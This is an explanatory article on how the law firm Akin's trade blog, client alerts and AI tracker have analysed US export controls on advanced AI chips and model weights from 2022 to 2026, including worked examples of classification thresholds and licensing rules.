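# Akin's AG Trade Law blog and its analysis of export controls on AI chips and model weights

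## What AG Trade Law is and where Akin writes about AI chips

The US law firm Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld, which now practices as Akin, launched its international trade blog, AG Trade Law, in 2015. Companies hire firms like Akin to work out what US export controls allow them to sell abroad, and to whom. Since October 2022, those controls have covered advanced chips for training and running AI models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the controls, has changed them many times since. Akin's lawyers have publicly explained many of those changes, but hardly any of that writing seems to be on the blog.

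### The blog

The firm announced the site, AGTradeLaw.com, on April 2, 2015, along with a Twitter account, @agtradelaw. Akin (2015) promised timely updates and analysis on export controls, customs, economic sanctions, trade remedies (such as duties on dumped or subsidized imports), trade policy, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the work of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. The blog is now on the firm's main website under the heading "Trade Law".

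In June 2026 the index of Akin's *Trade Law* listed eight posts, the oldest from September 2019 and the newest from July 19, 2024. Most concern the WTO and trade remedies, including a ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi, an arbitration over Colombia and frozen fries, and the subsidy contest between the United States and the European Union. One post is about export controls, and it dates from January 2022, nine months before the first AI chip controls. It introduces a comment that Kevin Wolf and Jasper Helder of Akin wrote for US and EU officials with Emily Kilcrease of the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that a recent US-EU joint statement was more important than most people had noticed, because the EU had publicly agreed that export controls could be used for more than stopping the spread of weapons.

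The blog has more than those eight posts, since its index has category filters and shows different posts in different views. In September 2025 the index showed a short post on British sanctions against Russia, and in November it showed older posts on the renegotiation of NAFTA, steel imports and a customs dispute over garage door openers. No view shows a post later than July 2024 or any post on AI chips. A chip post could still be in the archive, but the blog looks close to dormant, with only one visible post after February 2023. Anyone who wants Akin's reading of the chip rules has to look elsewhere on the firm's site.

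### Alerts, tracker and newsletter

Akin's detailed analysis is in its client alerts, which are public notes that a law firm writes to explain a new rule to clients and potential clients. *BIS Imposes New Controls* (2022), Akin's alert on the first chip controls, appeared on October 27, 2022, twenty days after the rules. It runs to roughly 7,000 words and cites section numbers of the regulations throughout. It is meant for companies and individual US citizens who have business in China's chip, AI or supercomputer supply chains and need to know whether to change their plans. The alert ends with a list of fifteen lawyers in Washington, Los Angeles, Hong Kong, Beijing and London, including Wolf. They are listed as contacts, not authors, so no particular sentence should be credited to Wolf.

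Much shorter pieces go into a database called the AI Law and Regulation Tracker. *Akin Debuts AI Law & Regulation Info Tracker* (Weld, 2024) reported its launch on August 2, 2024. Akin pitched it to companies trying to keep up with legal changes that affect their use of AI. Akin's *AI Law & Regulation Tracker* (2024) covers legislation, lawsuits, enforcement and new rules in the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. A typical entry has a date, a jurisdiction and one paragraph, with no named author. For instance, Akin's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023) takes about 200 words to cover three rules that BIS released the same day. It gives the rules' purpose and the deadline for public comments, and links to a full write-up. Later Akin entries include *BIS Announces New Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Controls*, on chipmaking tools and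 high-bandwidth memory, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* and, four months later, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

Akin also publishes Akin Intelligence, a news digest for general corporate readers in which export controls are one topic among many. The firm calls it monthly, though several issues cover two months. The November-December 2024 issue, from Akin (2025), opens with the AI Diffusion Rule, a BIS rule of January 2025 that would have required licenses worldwide for advanced AI chips. It also covers the new memory controls and a letter from two senators asking government auditors whether AI export controls protect human rights. The rest of the issue covers other subjects, including AI in medical devices, Medicare, false advertising, the EU's AI Act and a Chinese contract dispute over a virtual livestream host. The issue lists 27 lawyers as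 contacts, only three of whom were also contacts for the 2022 alert, and Wolf is not one of them. The most recent issue found covers August and September 2025, and Akin posted it to a legal news site on October 30, 2025.

Akin's paid service, OverRuled, is more current and has modules on sanctions and on BIS export controls. Its feed, which includes *New Updates for 09-Jan-2026* (2026), has entries as late as June 2, 2026. The free entries announce that the firm has updated a module, but only subscribers can read the analysis. So a gap in Akin's free writing is weak evidence that its lawyers have stopped following a subject.

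All the free material carries much the same disclaimer that it is "attorney advertising", is for information only, and is not legal advice. The newsletter's version adds that readers should not act on the contents without consulting a lawyer, and that receiving it does not make anyone a client. These disclaimers are standard for law firms, but the main text of the 2022 alert includes a less routine warning that no alert can replace legal advice, and that this one especially cannot because the rules are so long and complicated.

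### Kevin Wolf

Wolf is the best known of Akin's export control lawyers, largely because he used to run the US export control system. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Kevin J. Wolf* (2016), he spent nearly 17 years at the law firm Bryan Cave before becoming Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration on February 19, 2010. He led BIS's licensing and rule-writing in that job until 2017. While in office he was also one of the main architects of Export Control Reform, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Kevin Wolf*. This Obama administration project reorganized US controls on defense trade, in part by moving less sensitive military items from the State Department's strict rules to the Commerce Department's more flexible ones.

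Akin (2017) announced on January 23 that Wolf had joined as a partner and brought Steve Emme, his senior adviser at Commerce, with him. As far as public records show, Wolf is still at the firm. Akin's *Kevin J. Wolf* listed him as a partner in February 2026, the legal directory Chambers ranked him among the firm's lawyers in June, and in August CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, described him as an Akin partner and former CSET fellow. He has often testified before Congress and has published policy proposals under his own name, separately from the firm's alerts.

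According to the firm's biography, he advises US semiconductor and other technology companies on complying with export rules, including the rules on dealing with blacklisted foreign firms. He also works closer to the government's side, as the Special Compliance Officer who monitors whether a defense contractor is keeping to a settlement with the State Department. Akin counts leading semiconductor trade associations and manufacturers throughout the supply chain among its clients. It therefore explains chip rules to the businesses that have to obey them, some of which are its clients.

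### How an export control works

Akin writes its alerts for readers who already know how export controls work. For example, a distributor in California might have a stock of servers built around the H200, an Nvidia AI chip, that a cloud company in Malaysia wants to buy. Whether the distributor can export them depends on several factors.

The distributor first has to know whether the servers are "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, which are BIS's rules for commercial goods and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Anything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, including servers in a Californian warehouse, and American-made goods remain subject to it after they leave. Goods made abroad are mostly not subject to it, but foreign direct product rules create a large exception by applying US export law to goods made with specified US technology,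 software or equipment. Chip factories everywhere use some American tools, so Washington can use these rules to regulate a chip that has never been in America. Wolf told the *New York Times*, in remarks that Akin republished, that one US tool among a hundred others "taints any wafer moving across the line". This is slightly too simple, because the rules also have conditions about what the product is and where it is going.

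The next step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A is hardware, D is software, E is technology). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced computing chips that pass certain performance thresholds, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The Malaysian order falls under 4A090. An item with no ECCN of its own, such as office furniture, goes into a residual class called EAR99 and rarely needs a license.

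Whether an item needs a license depends on its destination as well as its ECCN. Advanced computing chips need one for China, which belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, added license requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Bureau considers chips sent there more likely than normal to end up elsewhere. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The cloud company in the example is Malaysian, so the distributor needs a license. The EAR also cover later shipping the servers from Malaysia to a third country, which is a "reexport", or handing them to another user inside Malaysia, which is a "transfer (in-country)".

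An export can require a license solely because of who the buyer is or how the item will be used. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, and exports to them need a license whatever country they are in. According to Mondaq, advanced chips have also needed a license since November 2023 if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. If the Malaysian cloud company were a subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm, the distributor would have needed a license under the older rule too.

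End-use controls depend on what somebody will do with an item and can apply even if the item is on no list. The November 2026 rule added one for cloud computing. An exporter now needs a license if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Knowledge in the EAR includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask. The control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. The duty continues after delivery, so if the Malaysian company took on a large Chinese AI developer as a customer a year later, it would have to get a license itself.

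BIS can also impose a requirement on one company through what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, without writing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent one to the AI developer Anthropic on June 12, 2026, requiring a license before any export of its Mythos and Fable models or their release to any foreign person, including foreign employees. The law firm called the step unprecedented, with reason, since earlier chip controls had mostly concerned hardware and the means of making it. BIS had used such letters before, though. Several US chip companies reportedly received them in the summer of 2022, and the October rules then extended similar obligations to everyone.

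Even when a shipment would normally require a license, the distributor may qualify for a license exception, which lets it ship without applying if certain conditions are met. The 2022 rules kept a few exceptions available, with limits, for advanced chips, including those for replacement parts, software bug fixes and government use, but not for shipments to organizations on the Entity List. None of these exceptions covers a first sale of new servers to a private cloud company.

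That leaves an application to BIS, which decides it together with other departments. The outcome depends largely on the review policy in the regulations. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open and BIS weighs the particular buyer, use and safeguards. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau, without changing the license requirement. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the limits as a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the bit length of its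 operations.

The softer policy has conditions, including independent laboratory testing in the United States before export. Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The Californian distributor would therefore have some hope of a license to sell its H200s to a buyer in Shanghai, while the Malaysian company should expect a refusal if it applied to send on the same chips.

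## How Akin explained the 2022 controls on AI chips for China

BIS released its first controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. Akin's *BIS Imposes New Controls to Limit the Development and Production* (2022) covers the whole rule, only part of which concerns AI chips. Most of the rest deals with supercomputers, the factories that could make advanced chips in China, and the machines in them.

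### What was new

Since the end of the Cold War, the United States had mostly used export controls to keep track of weapons and the goods needed to make them, and had coordinated its lists with partner countries. China already faced heavy restrictions. Companies could not export to China anything designed for military, intelligence or space use. They needed a license even for many ordinary commercial products if they knew a Chinese military user would get them. The index to BIS's existing list of dual-use goods ran to 77 pages.

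In Akin's account, the October rule was different because it was unilateral, aimed at one country, and applied to essentially commercial goods several stages earlier in the supply chain than usual. An AI chip goes into a computer, which may train a model, which may help somebody design a weapon. The rule also covered even earlier stages, including the machines that make the chips and the components of those machines.

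Akin traced the policy to a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given the month before. Sullivan said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". In the rule itself, BIS gave a narrower reason: the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, so a chip sold to a civilian buyer could end up in a weapons program. Sullivan's reason could justify controlling almost any useful chip, while BIS's applies only to chips that could reach the military. Akin reported both, and said that the rule "largely implements" the export control part of Sullivan's vision.

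### US persons and the word "facilitate"

The alert starts with the restrictions on "US persons", a term that covers companies incorporated in the United States (including their foreign branches), US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, refugees and asylees in the United States, and anyone else in the country. US persons had for decades needed a license to support foreign missile, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs, even with goods that US export law did not otherwise cover. BIS extended this requirement to advanced chip factories in China. US persons now needed a license to ship foreign-made goods to these factories, to "facilitate" such shipments, or to service equipment there. For example, an American engineer employed by a Dutch company needed a license to repair a Japanese machine in one of these factories.

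A factory counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips, such as processors, with non-planar transistors or at a production node of 16/14 nanometers or less
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Akin noted that the EAR define a "facility" as a building or outdoor area. The restrictions therefore also covered an old production line making simple chips if it shared a building with an advanced one. US persons who did not know what a factory made still needed a license to supply it with most kinds of chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

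BIS did not define "facilitate", so Akin turned to the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions and often uses the word. In some OFAC sanctions programs, a US company counts as facilitating if it changes its policies so that a foreign affiliate can accept a contract the US company could not perform, or if it refers a forbidden order to a foreign firm. Akin suggested that companies might want to consider this approach until BIS stated its own, but warned that BIS was not bound by it.

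That advice is cautious because OFAC's reading is broad. A company that followed it would probably be safe under whatever BIS decided, but might turn down some lawful business. A year later BIS added clarifications to the regulations, including an exclusion for administrative and clerical work, according to Akin's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* (2023).

### Forbidden end uses

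The alert next describes the end-use controls, which applied to anyone, American or not, who shipped goods subject to the EAR. An exporter needed a license for any such item, however ordinary, if it knew the item would be used to develop or produce chips at an advanced Chinese factory. The control on goods for building chipmaking machines in China was wider because it applied no matter how simple the chips those machines would make.

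BIS also required a license for most chips and computers on its control list if they were for a supercomputer in China, even if only for repairs. It defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and has a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 in single precision (32-bit). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and 41,600 cubic feet is the volume of a room about 64 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling. On its face, the definition excludes an equally powerful system that takes up more space.

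Sellers often do not know where their products end up, particularly if they sell through distributors. BIS called it "good compliance practice" to ask a distributor who the final customer is, or to get a written statement that the distributor understands the rules. Akin wrote more bluntly that BIS was "basically telling" companies in the United States and abroad to take active steps to find out whether their electronics were going to one of the forbidden uses. Akin's sentence is probably more useful to a reader without a compliance department than the long BIS passage it explains.

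### Which chips the rule covered

In 2022, ECCN 3A090, the new classification for advanced computing chips, covered chips that met two conditions. A chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips (not counting volatile memory) at a combined rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more across all its connections in both directions. It also had to score at least 4,800 for processing performance.

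The score is the chip's speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the multiplication stops that from inflating the score. Nvidia's A100, then one of the main chips for training AI models, can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's published specifications. On 8-bit numbers it manages 624 trillion. The result is the same either way:

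16 × 312 = 4,992

8 × 624 = 4,992

The A100 is therefore 4% over the processing threshold. Its NVLink connections to other Nvidia chips run at 600 GB/s, so it also meets the other condition and falls under 3A090.

Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same processing speed but only 400 GB/s of NVLink. Its standard PCIe connection added 64 GB/s, for a total of 464 GB/s. The A800 still scored 4,992, but 3A090 didn't cover it because its transfer rate was well below the 600 GB/s threshold. Link speed matters for AI because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but a buyer who could work around the slower links still had the A100's full computing power.

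The A800 still faced some controls. BIS had also created a lower category, 3A991.p, for chips with at least 8 TOPS or a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s. These chips needed no license for China in most cases, but they did for Russia and Belarus. The supercomputer control also covered 3A991, so an exporter needed a license if it knew that its A800s were going into a Chinese supercomputer. The limits on military users and Entity List companies applied too.

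Akin called ECCN 4A090, the classification for computers containing 3A090 chips, a "see-through" rule, borrowing a term from the State Department's arms export regulations. The EAR usually classifies a product by its own characteristics and not by its parts, and Akin described 4A090 as "a rare break" from that practice. A server that would otherwise need no license for China needed one if it contained a single A100. Akin identified a similar effect in BIS's 2023 rules for certain lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, applied the "see-through" label to BIS's November 2026 control on data centers with Chinese customers.

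BIS was more lenient about know-how. US export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, but the new China requirements for chip technology had no such rule, so a Californian chip designer could keep employing Chinese engineers without a new license. But Chinese design companies now needed a license to send their own advanced chip designs out of China if they had created them with software subject to the EAR, which made it harder for them to use foreign factories. BIS advised recipients abroad to confirm that the Chinese company had a license, and Akin added that few such licenses were likely to exist.

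### Chips made outside the United States

Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so BIS relied on foreign direct product rules to control them. It had written one aimed at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 2020 and two for Russia and Belarus in 2022. In October 2022 it expanded the Huawei approach to 28 other Chinese organizations and added two more rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. Akin counted seven "extraordinarily complex" ways a foreign-made item could now fall under such a rule.

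The 28 organizations were already on the Entity List. They include the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, the camera maker Dahua, seven national supercomputing centers and several universities. Akin described the result as 28 rules similar to the one for Huawei. The new rules covered slightly more foreign goods because they also counted products of US encryption technology. BIS would normally refuse licenses for the 28, but was more flexible about many of the goods going to Huawei. For some of the 28, it might make an exception for shipments needed to detect or treat infectious diseases.

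The advanced computing rule mattered most for AI. If a factory in Taiwan used American equipment to make a chip that met the 3A090 thresholds, and the seller knew the chip was going to China, it needed a US license. BIS published a model certificate that companies could ask their suppliers to sign, but said that companies with a signed certificate still had to make their own checks. Akin summarized the rule in about a page and warned that the actual text was "far more complicated than this summary".

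The supercomputer rule largely duplicated the end-use control. Akin concluded that anything for a Chinese supercomputer would probably need a license unless its maker had at no stage used US technology, software or equipment covered by the EAR.

### Licenses and unanswered questions

BIS would refuse most applications under a presumption of denial. It promised case-by-case review for some factories and other operations in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or in places such as South Korea and Taiwan. Akin noted press reports that some of these companies had already received one-year licenses. A temporary general license, valid until April 7, 2023, let companies from outside China and other countries of concern keep assembling and testing the newly controlled chips in China, as long as the final users were elsewhere.

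Akin said its alert would not discuss how markets or the Chinese government might react, whether the controls would be effective, what unintended consequences they might have, or whether allies would adopt similar ones. It promised to comment on those questions separately, and Wolf has done so in testimony and articles. Akin predicted that the rule would disrupt trade in older, simpler chips, at least until companies worked out what it covered. It also expected the rule to contain mistakes and ambiguities that BIS would need to fix, and encouraged readers to report them before the comment period closed on December 12, 2022.

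That was reasonable advice to clients, some of whom had a commercial interest in how BIS fixed them. The alert gives both thresholds that Nvidia had to work with, but does not discuss the possibility of a company designing a chip to fall just below them.

### The October 2023 revision

A year later, on October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap with three rules, including *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which rewrote the chip test. Akin published a full alert a week after that.

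BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition and began calling the score "total processing performance". A score of 4,800 or more was now enough to put a chip in 3A090.a, the stricter part of the classification. The A800 scored 4,992, so it now needed a license. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, companies could have sold large numbers of small, efficient chips that each scored under 4,800.

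| Classification | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A data center chip that scores 2,000 and has an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it falls under 3A090.a. If the area is 500 square millimeters, the density is 4.0 and the chip falls under 3A090.b. At 800 square millimeters, the density is 2.5 and the chip is outside 3A090. Chips scoring below 4,800 were also exempt if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centers. For some other chips, BIS created a license exception that let exporters ship to China after giving 25 days' notice.

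The 2023 rules also expanded the license requirements for advanced chips to cover more than 40 countries, to discourage buyers from routing chips to China through other markets. BIS also added 13 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including units of the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. The rules introduced the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad because BIS worried that such companies would train models in foreign data centers. That requirement has outlasted several changes of policy. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance of May 31, 2026 in which BIS confirmed that it remained fully in force.

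Akin explained the purpose of the controls in two different ways. In a short tracker entry, Akin said that they aimed, in large part, to inhibit the development of "frontier" AI models in China. In *Thomas Krueger Discusses New Export Controls of AI Chips with Media* (2023), the firm republished remarks by Krueger, a senior policy adviser at Akin, who told Reuters that the "organizing principle" was to focus on capabilities that could enable Chinese military systems, and that officials were "not interested in going after broad consumer applications".

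The two accounts are consistent only if advanced AI models are a military capability. BIS argued that they are, because they can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. But frontier models also have many civilian uses, and restricting the chips used to train them affects those uses too. Krueger's description is more persuasive as an account of the exemption for chips outside data centers than of the rule as a whole.

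Krueger also told Politico that it was "safe to assume" the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to the new controls on chipmaking equipment, since the Biden administration valued cooperation with allies. This inference was plausible, because the Netherlands and Japan are home to major makers of that equipment and Akin's alert says that BIS had brought its list into line with theirs. The controls on equipment, at least, were becoming less unilateral than in 2022. Krueger praised BIS in comments to Law360 for dropping controls on tools that companies use only after a chip has been made, and concentrating on the front end of production.

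### H200 exports since January 2026

Until late 2025, each major revision of the controls had made it harder to sell AI chips to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed in January 2026 by moving to case-by-case license review, which it explained in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

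The policy's processing limit of 21,000 is far above the 2022 threshold. BIS names two chips as examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which score about 15,800 and 20,900 by their makers' published specifications. BIS seems to have set the limit just above the MI325X's score. The H200's score is more than three times that of the A100, which BIS set out to keep from China in 2022.

To qualify for the new policy, an applicant must meet many conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security rule, several of which protect American buyers. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, exports must not delay any US customer's order, and making chips for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US users. A company's total exports of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped of that product to US customers.

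Other conditions concern what happens to the chips in China. The buyer cannot be a military user and must have procedures to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips over the internet. The applicant must give BIS a list of planned remote customers from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS probably could not reliably detect a breach of that last condition, since weights are files that can be copied.

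The laboratory tests on a sample from every shipment can be expensive for chips made abroad, because the exporter first has to bring the chips into the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that a 25% tariff applies to imports of chips in much the same performance range, unless they help build up the US technology supply chain.

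Akin does not appear to have published a free analysis of the January 2026 rule, although its paying subscribers may have received one. Its earlier alerts still help explain why exporting an H200 to China requires a license, but they are out of date on how likely an exporter is to get one.

BIS expected the new policy to bring about 100 more applications a year, but sales were slow to start. Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China by February 24, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to its article *U.S.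 Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

China was also controlling imports of the chips. James reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent after the Chinese government approved them. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. By November 18 it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

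## How Akin explained the AI Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS already required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China and a few dozen other countries. The rule extended that requirement to the whole world and added an export classification for AI model weights. Akin summarized the rule in its AI tracker the next day and wrote another entry in May, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Both entries are accurate but short, and they omit some details that later proved important.

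### Worldwide licensing and its exceptions

Akin described the rule as a three-part strategy. BIS would require a license to send advanced computing chips, or the weights of the most advanced models, to any buyer in any country. It would make exceptions for countries, buyers and quantities of chips that posed a relatively low risk of diversion or misuse. It would also set security conditions for storing advanced models, or building large clusters of chips, in riskier places abroad.

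Akin's description of the rule is a slightly shortened version of the one by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rest of the entry lists eight changes to the regulations but omits the countries and quantities that determined who could buy what. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) favored 18 US partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license if they certified, among other things, that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. The existing strict rules for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau did not change.

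Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, fell in between. Buyers there had three main ways to get chips, each with a limit on total processing performance. The right-hand column converts each limit into a number of Nvidia H200s, which have a total processing performance of about 15,800 per chip.

| Route | Limit on total processing performance | Approximate number of H200s |
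|---|---|---|
| License exception for small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| "National validated end user" status | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

BIS set the limits for validated companies about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It was willing to raise a country's allocation, to at most double, if the government promised to protect the chips. American cloud companies with "universal" status, which let them build data centers in most of the world, had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the favored group.

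A server maker with a customer in Warsaw could have learned from Akin's entry that the rule would affect its sales. It would have had to read the rule or call a lawyer to learn that it could fill an order for 1,000 H200s with some paperwork but would need a license for 2,000.

### The control on model weights

The new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a model's architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and at least several months. A thief who gets the weights has permanent access to the model's full abilities, can more easily remove its safeguards, and can immediately send copies anywhere in the world.

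The control on model weights, 4E091, did not apply to weights that a developer had already published for anyone to download. BIS thought that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none that had reached the control's threshold. Developers could also do a limited amount of further training on an open model and keep the new weights unpublished without the control applying to them.

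If the weights were closed, the developer had to count the operations used in training. The threshold was 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips would take about a year to do that many 16-bit operations at maximum speed, and longer in practice. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities, and said it would consider better measures if they became available.

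BIS exempted even closed models above the threshold if they were trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. It argued that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free. As open models improved, 4E091 would therefore have applied to fewer closed ones.

For a model that was still covered, the answer depended on who would hold the weights in Warsaw. If the server belonged to the developer or to another company from the United States or one of the 18 partners, a license exception allowed the export, as long as the recipient had certain security measures in place. If the server belonged to a Polish company, the developer needed a license, and BIS would presume that it should refuse. (BIS was inconsistent here. In its overview of the weights control it promised a presumption of denial for every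 application, but in the detailed explanation it gave the 18 partners a presumption of approval.)

The developer's Polish customers could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces. The developer also would not have needed a license to let its own foreign employees work with the weights.

BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. It adapted the language of its rules for factories, treating a data center as the "plant", the servers as its "major components" and the weights as its product. If a French company trained a large closed model in France on chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights would be subject to the EAR too, wherever they went. Further training on other hardware would not change that. The rule extended US law far beyond the country's borders, although the license exceptions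 would have spared the company much of the burden.

Akin correctly reported that the control covered only closed models and came with its own foreign direct product rule. It did not mention the threshold of 10^26 training operations, so a developer could not tell from the entry whether its model was "most advanced" by BIS's definition.

### The guidance of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Akin's entry is much more detailed than its January entry and mostly covers three guidance documents that BIS released at the same time as the announcement.

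One document was a policy statement on companies that help train AI models for organizations headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. These companies might need a license if they exported chips for that purpose, transferred chips that were already abroad, or, if they were US persons, provided any support. The requirement applied if they had "knowledge" that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could also put a foreign company on the Entity List for such work even if it had broken no rule.

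Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, from June 2025, turns this into two questions for an exporter. The first is whether the chips or services will help train a model for a customer from China or another D:5 country. If so, that is a red flag the exporter has to investigate. The second is whether the exporter knows, or has good reason to believe, that the model is for one of the forbidden uses. Akin set out the same elements, but Morrison Foerster's version makes it easier to see what a compliance officer should do first.

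BIS also issued advice on spotting buyers who intend to pass chips on illegally. Akin explained that companies should make extra checks on new customers and cloud providers, especially outside a group of mostly allied countries. It added that a customer's refusal to answer questions may be a warning sign. Akin gave no examples of the new red flags, but Morrison Foerster gave several, including a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022 and one that shares an address with a blacklisted company.

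The third document concerned Chinese AI chips. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids companies to deal in an item if they know that somebody has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. BIS said that Chinese chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds had probably involved a violation, because their makers rely on US software, technology or equipment. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, pointed out that the prohibition covers buying, financing, using and servicing an item, so a data center in a third country could break US law by running on Ascend chips.

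Akin said a company could protect itself by confirming with its supplier that BIS had authorized the designer to send the production technology to the factory and the factory to send back the finished chip. Akin had written in 2022 that there were probably few licenses for sending Chinese designs to foreign factories, so in practice this advice was close to a warning not to buy. BIS made an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

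### What the May entry left open

Akin listed 4E091, the control on model weights, among the AI Diffusion Rule's additions, but did not say whether that control remained in effect. A reader could reasonably have inferred that BIS would not enforce it, since it was part of the rule. Akin also did not mention the October 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. The entry refers readers to a fuller client alert, "BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced Computing Items", which may have covered either point.

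Baker McKenzie wrote that 4E091, the control on model weights, had "effectively been removed" and that the 2023 requirement still applied. It also warned that BIS had not yet published a formal repeal, so the text of the regulations had not changed. Morrison Foerster was more cautious about the weights. It said that BIS had not specifically addressed them and that the control might disappear or come back in another form. On chips, it said only that the 2022 and 2023 controls remained.

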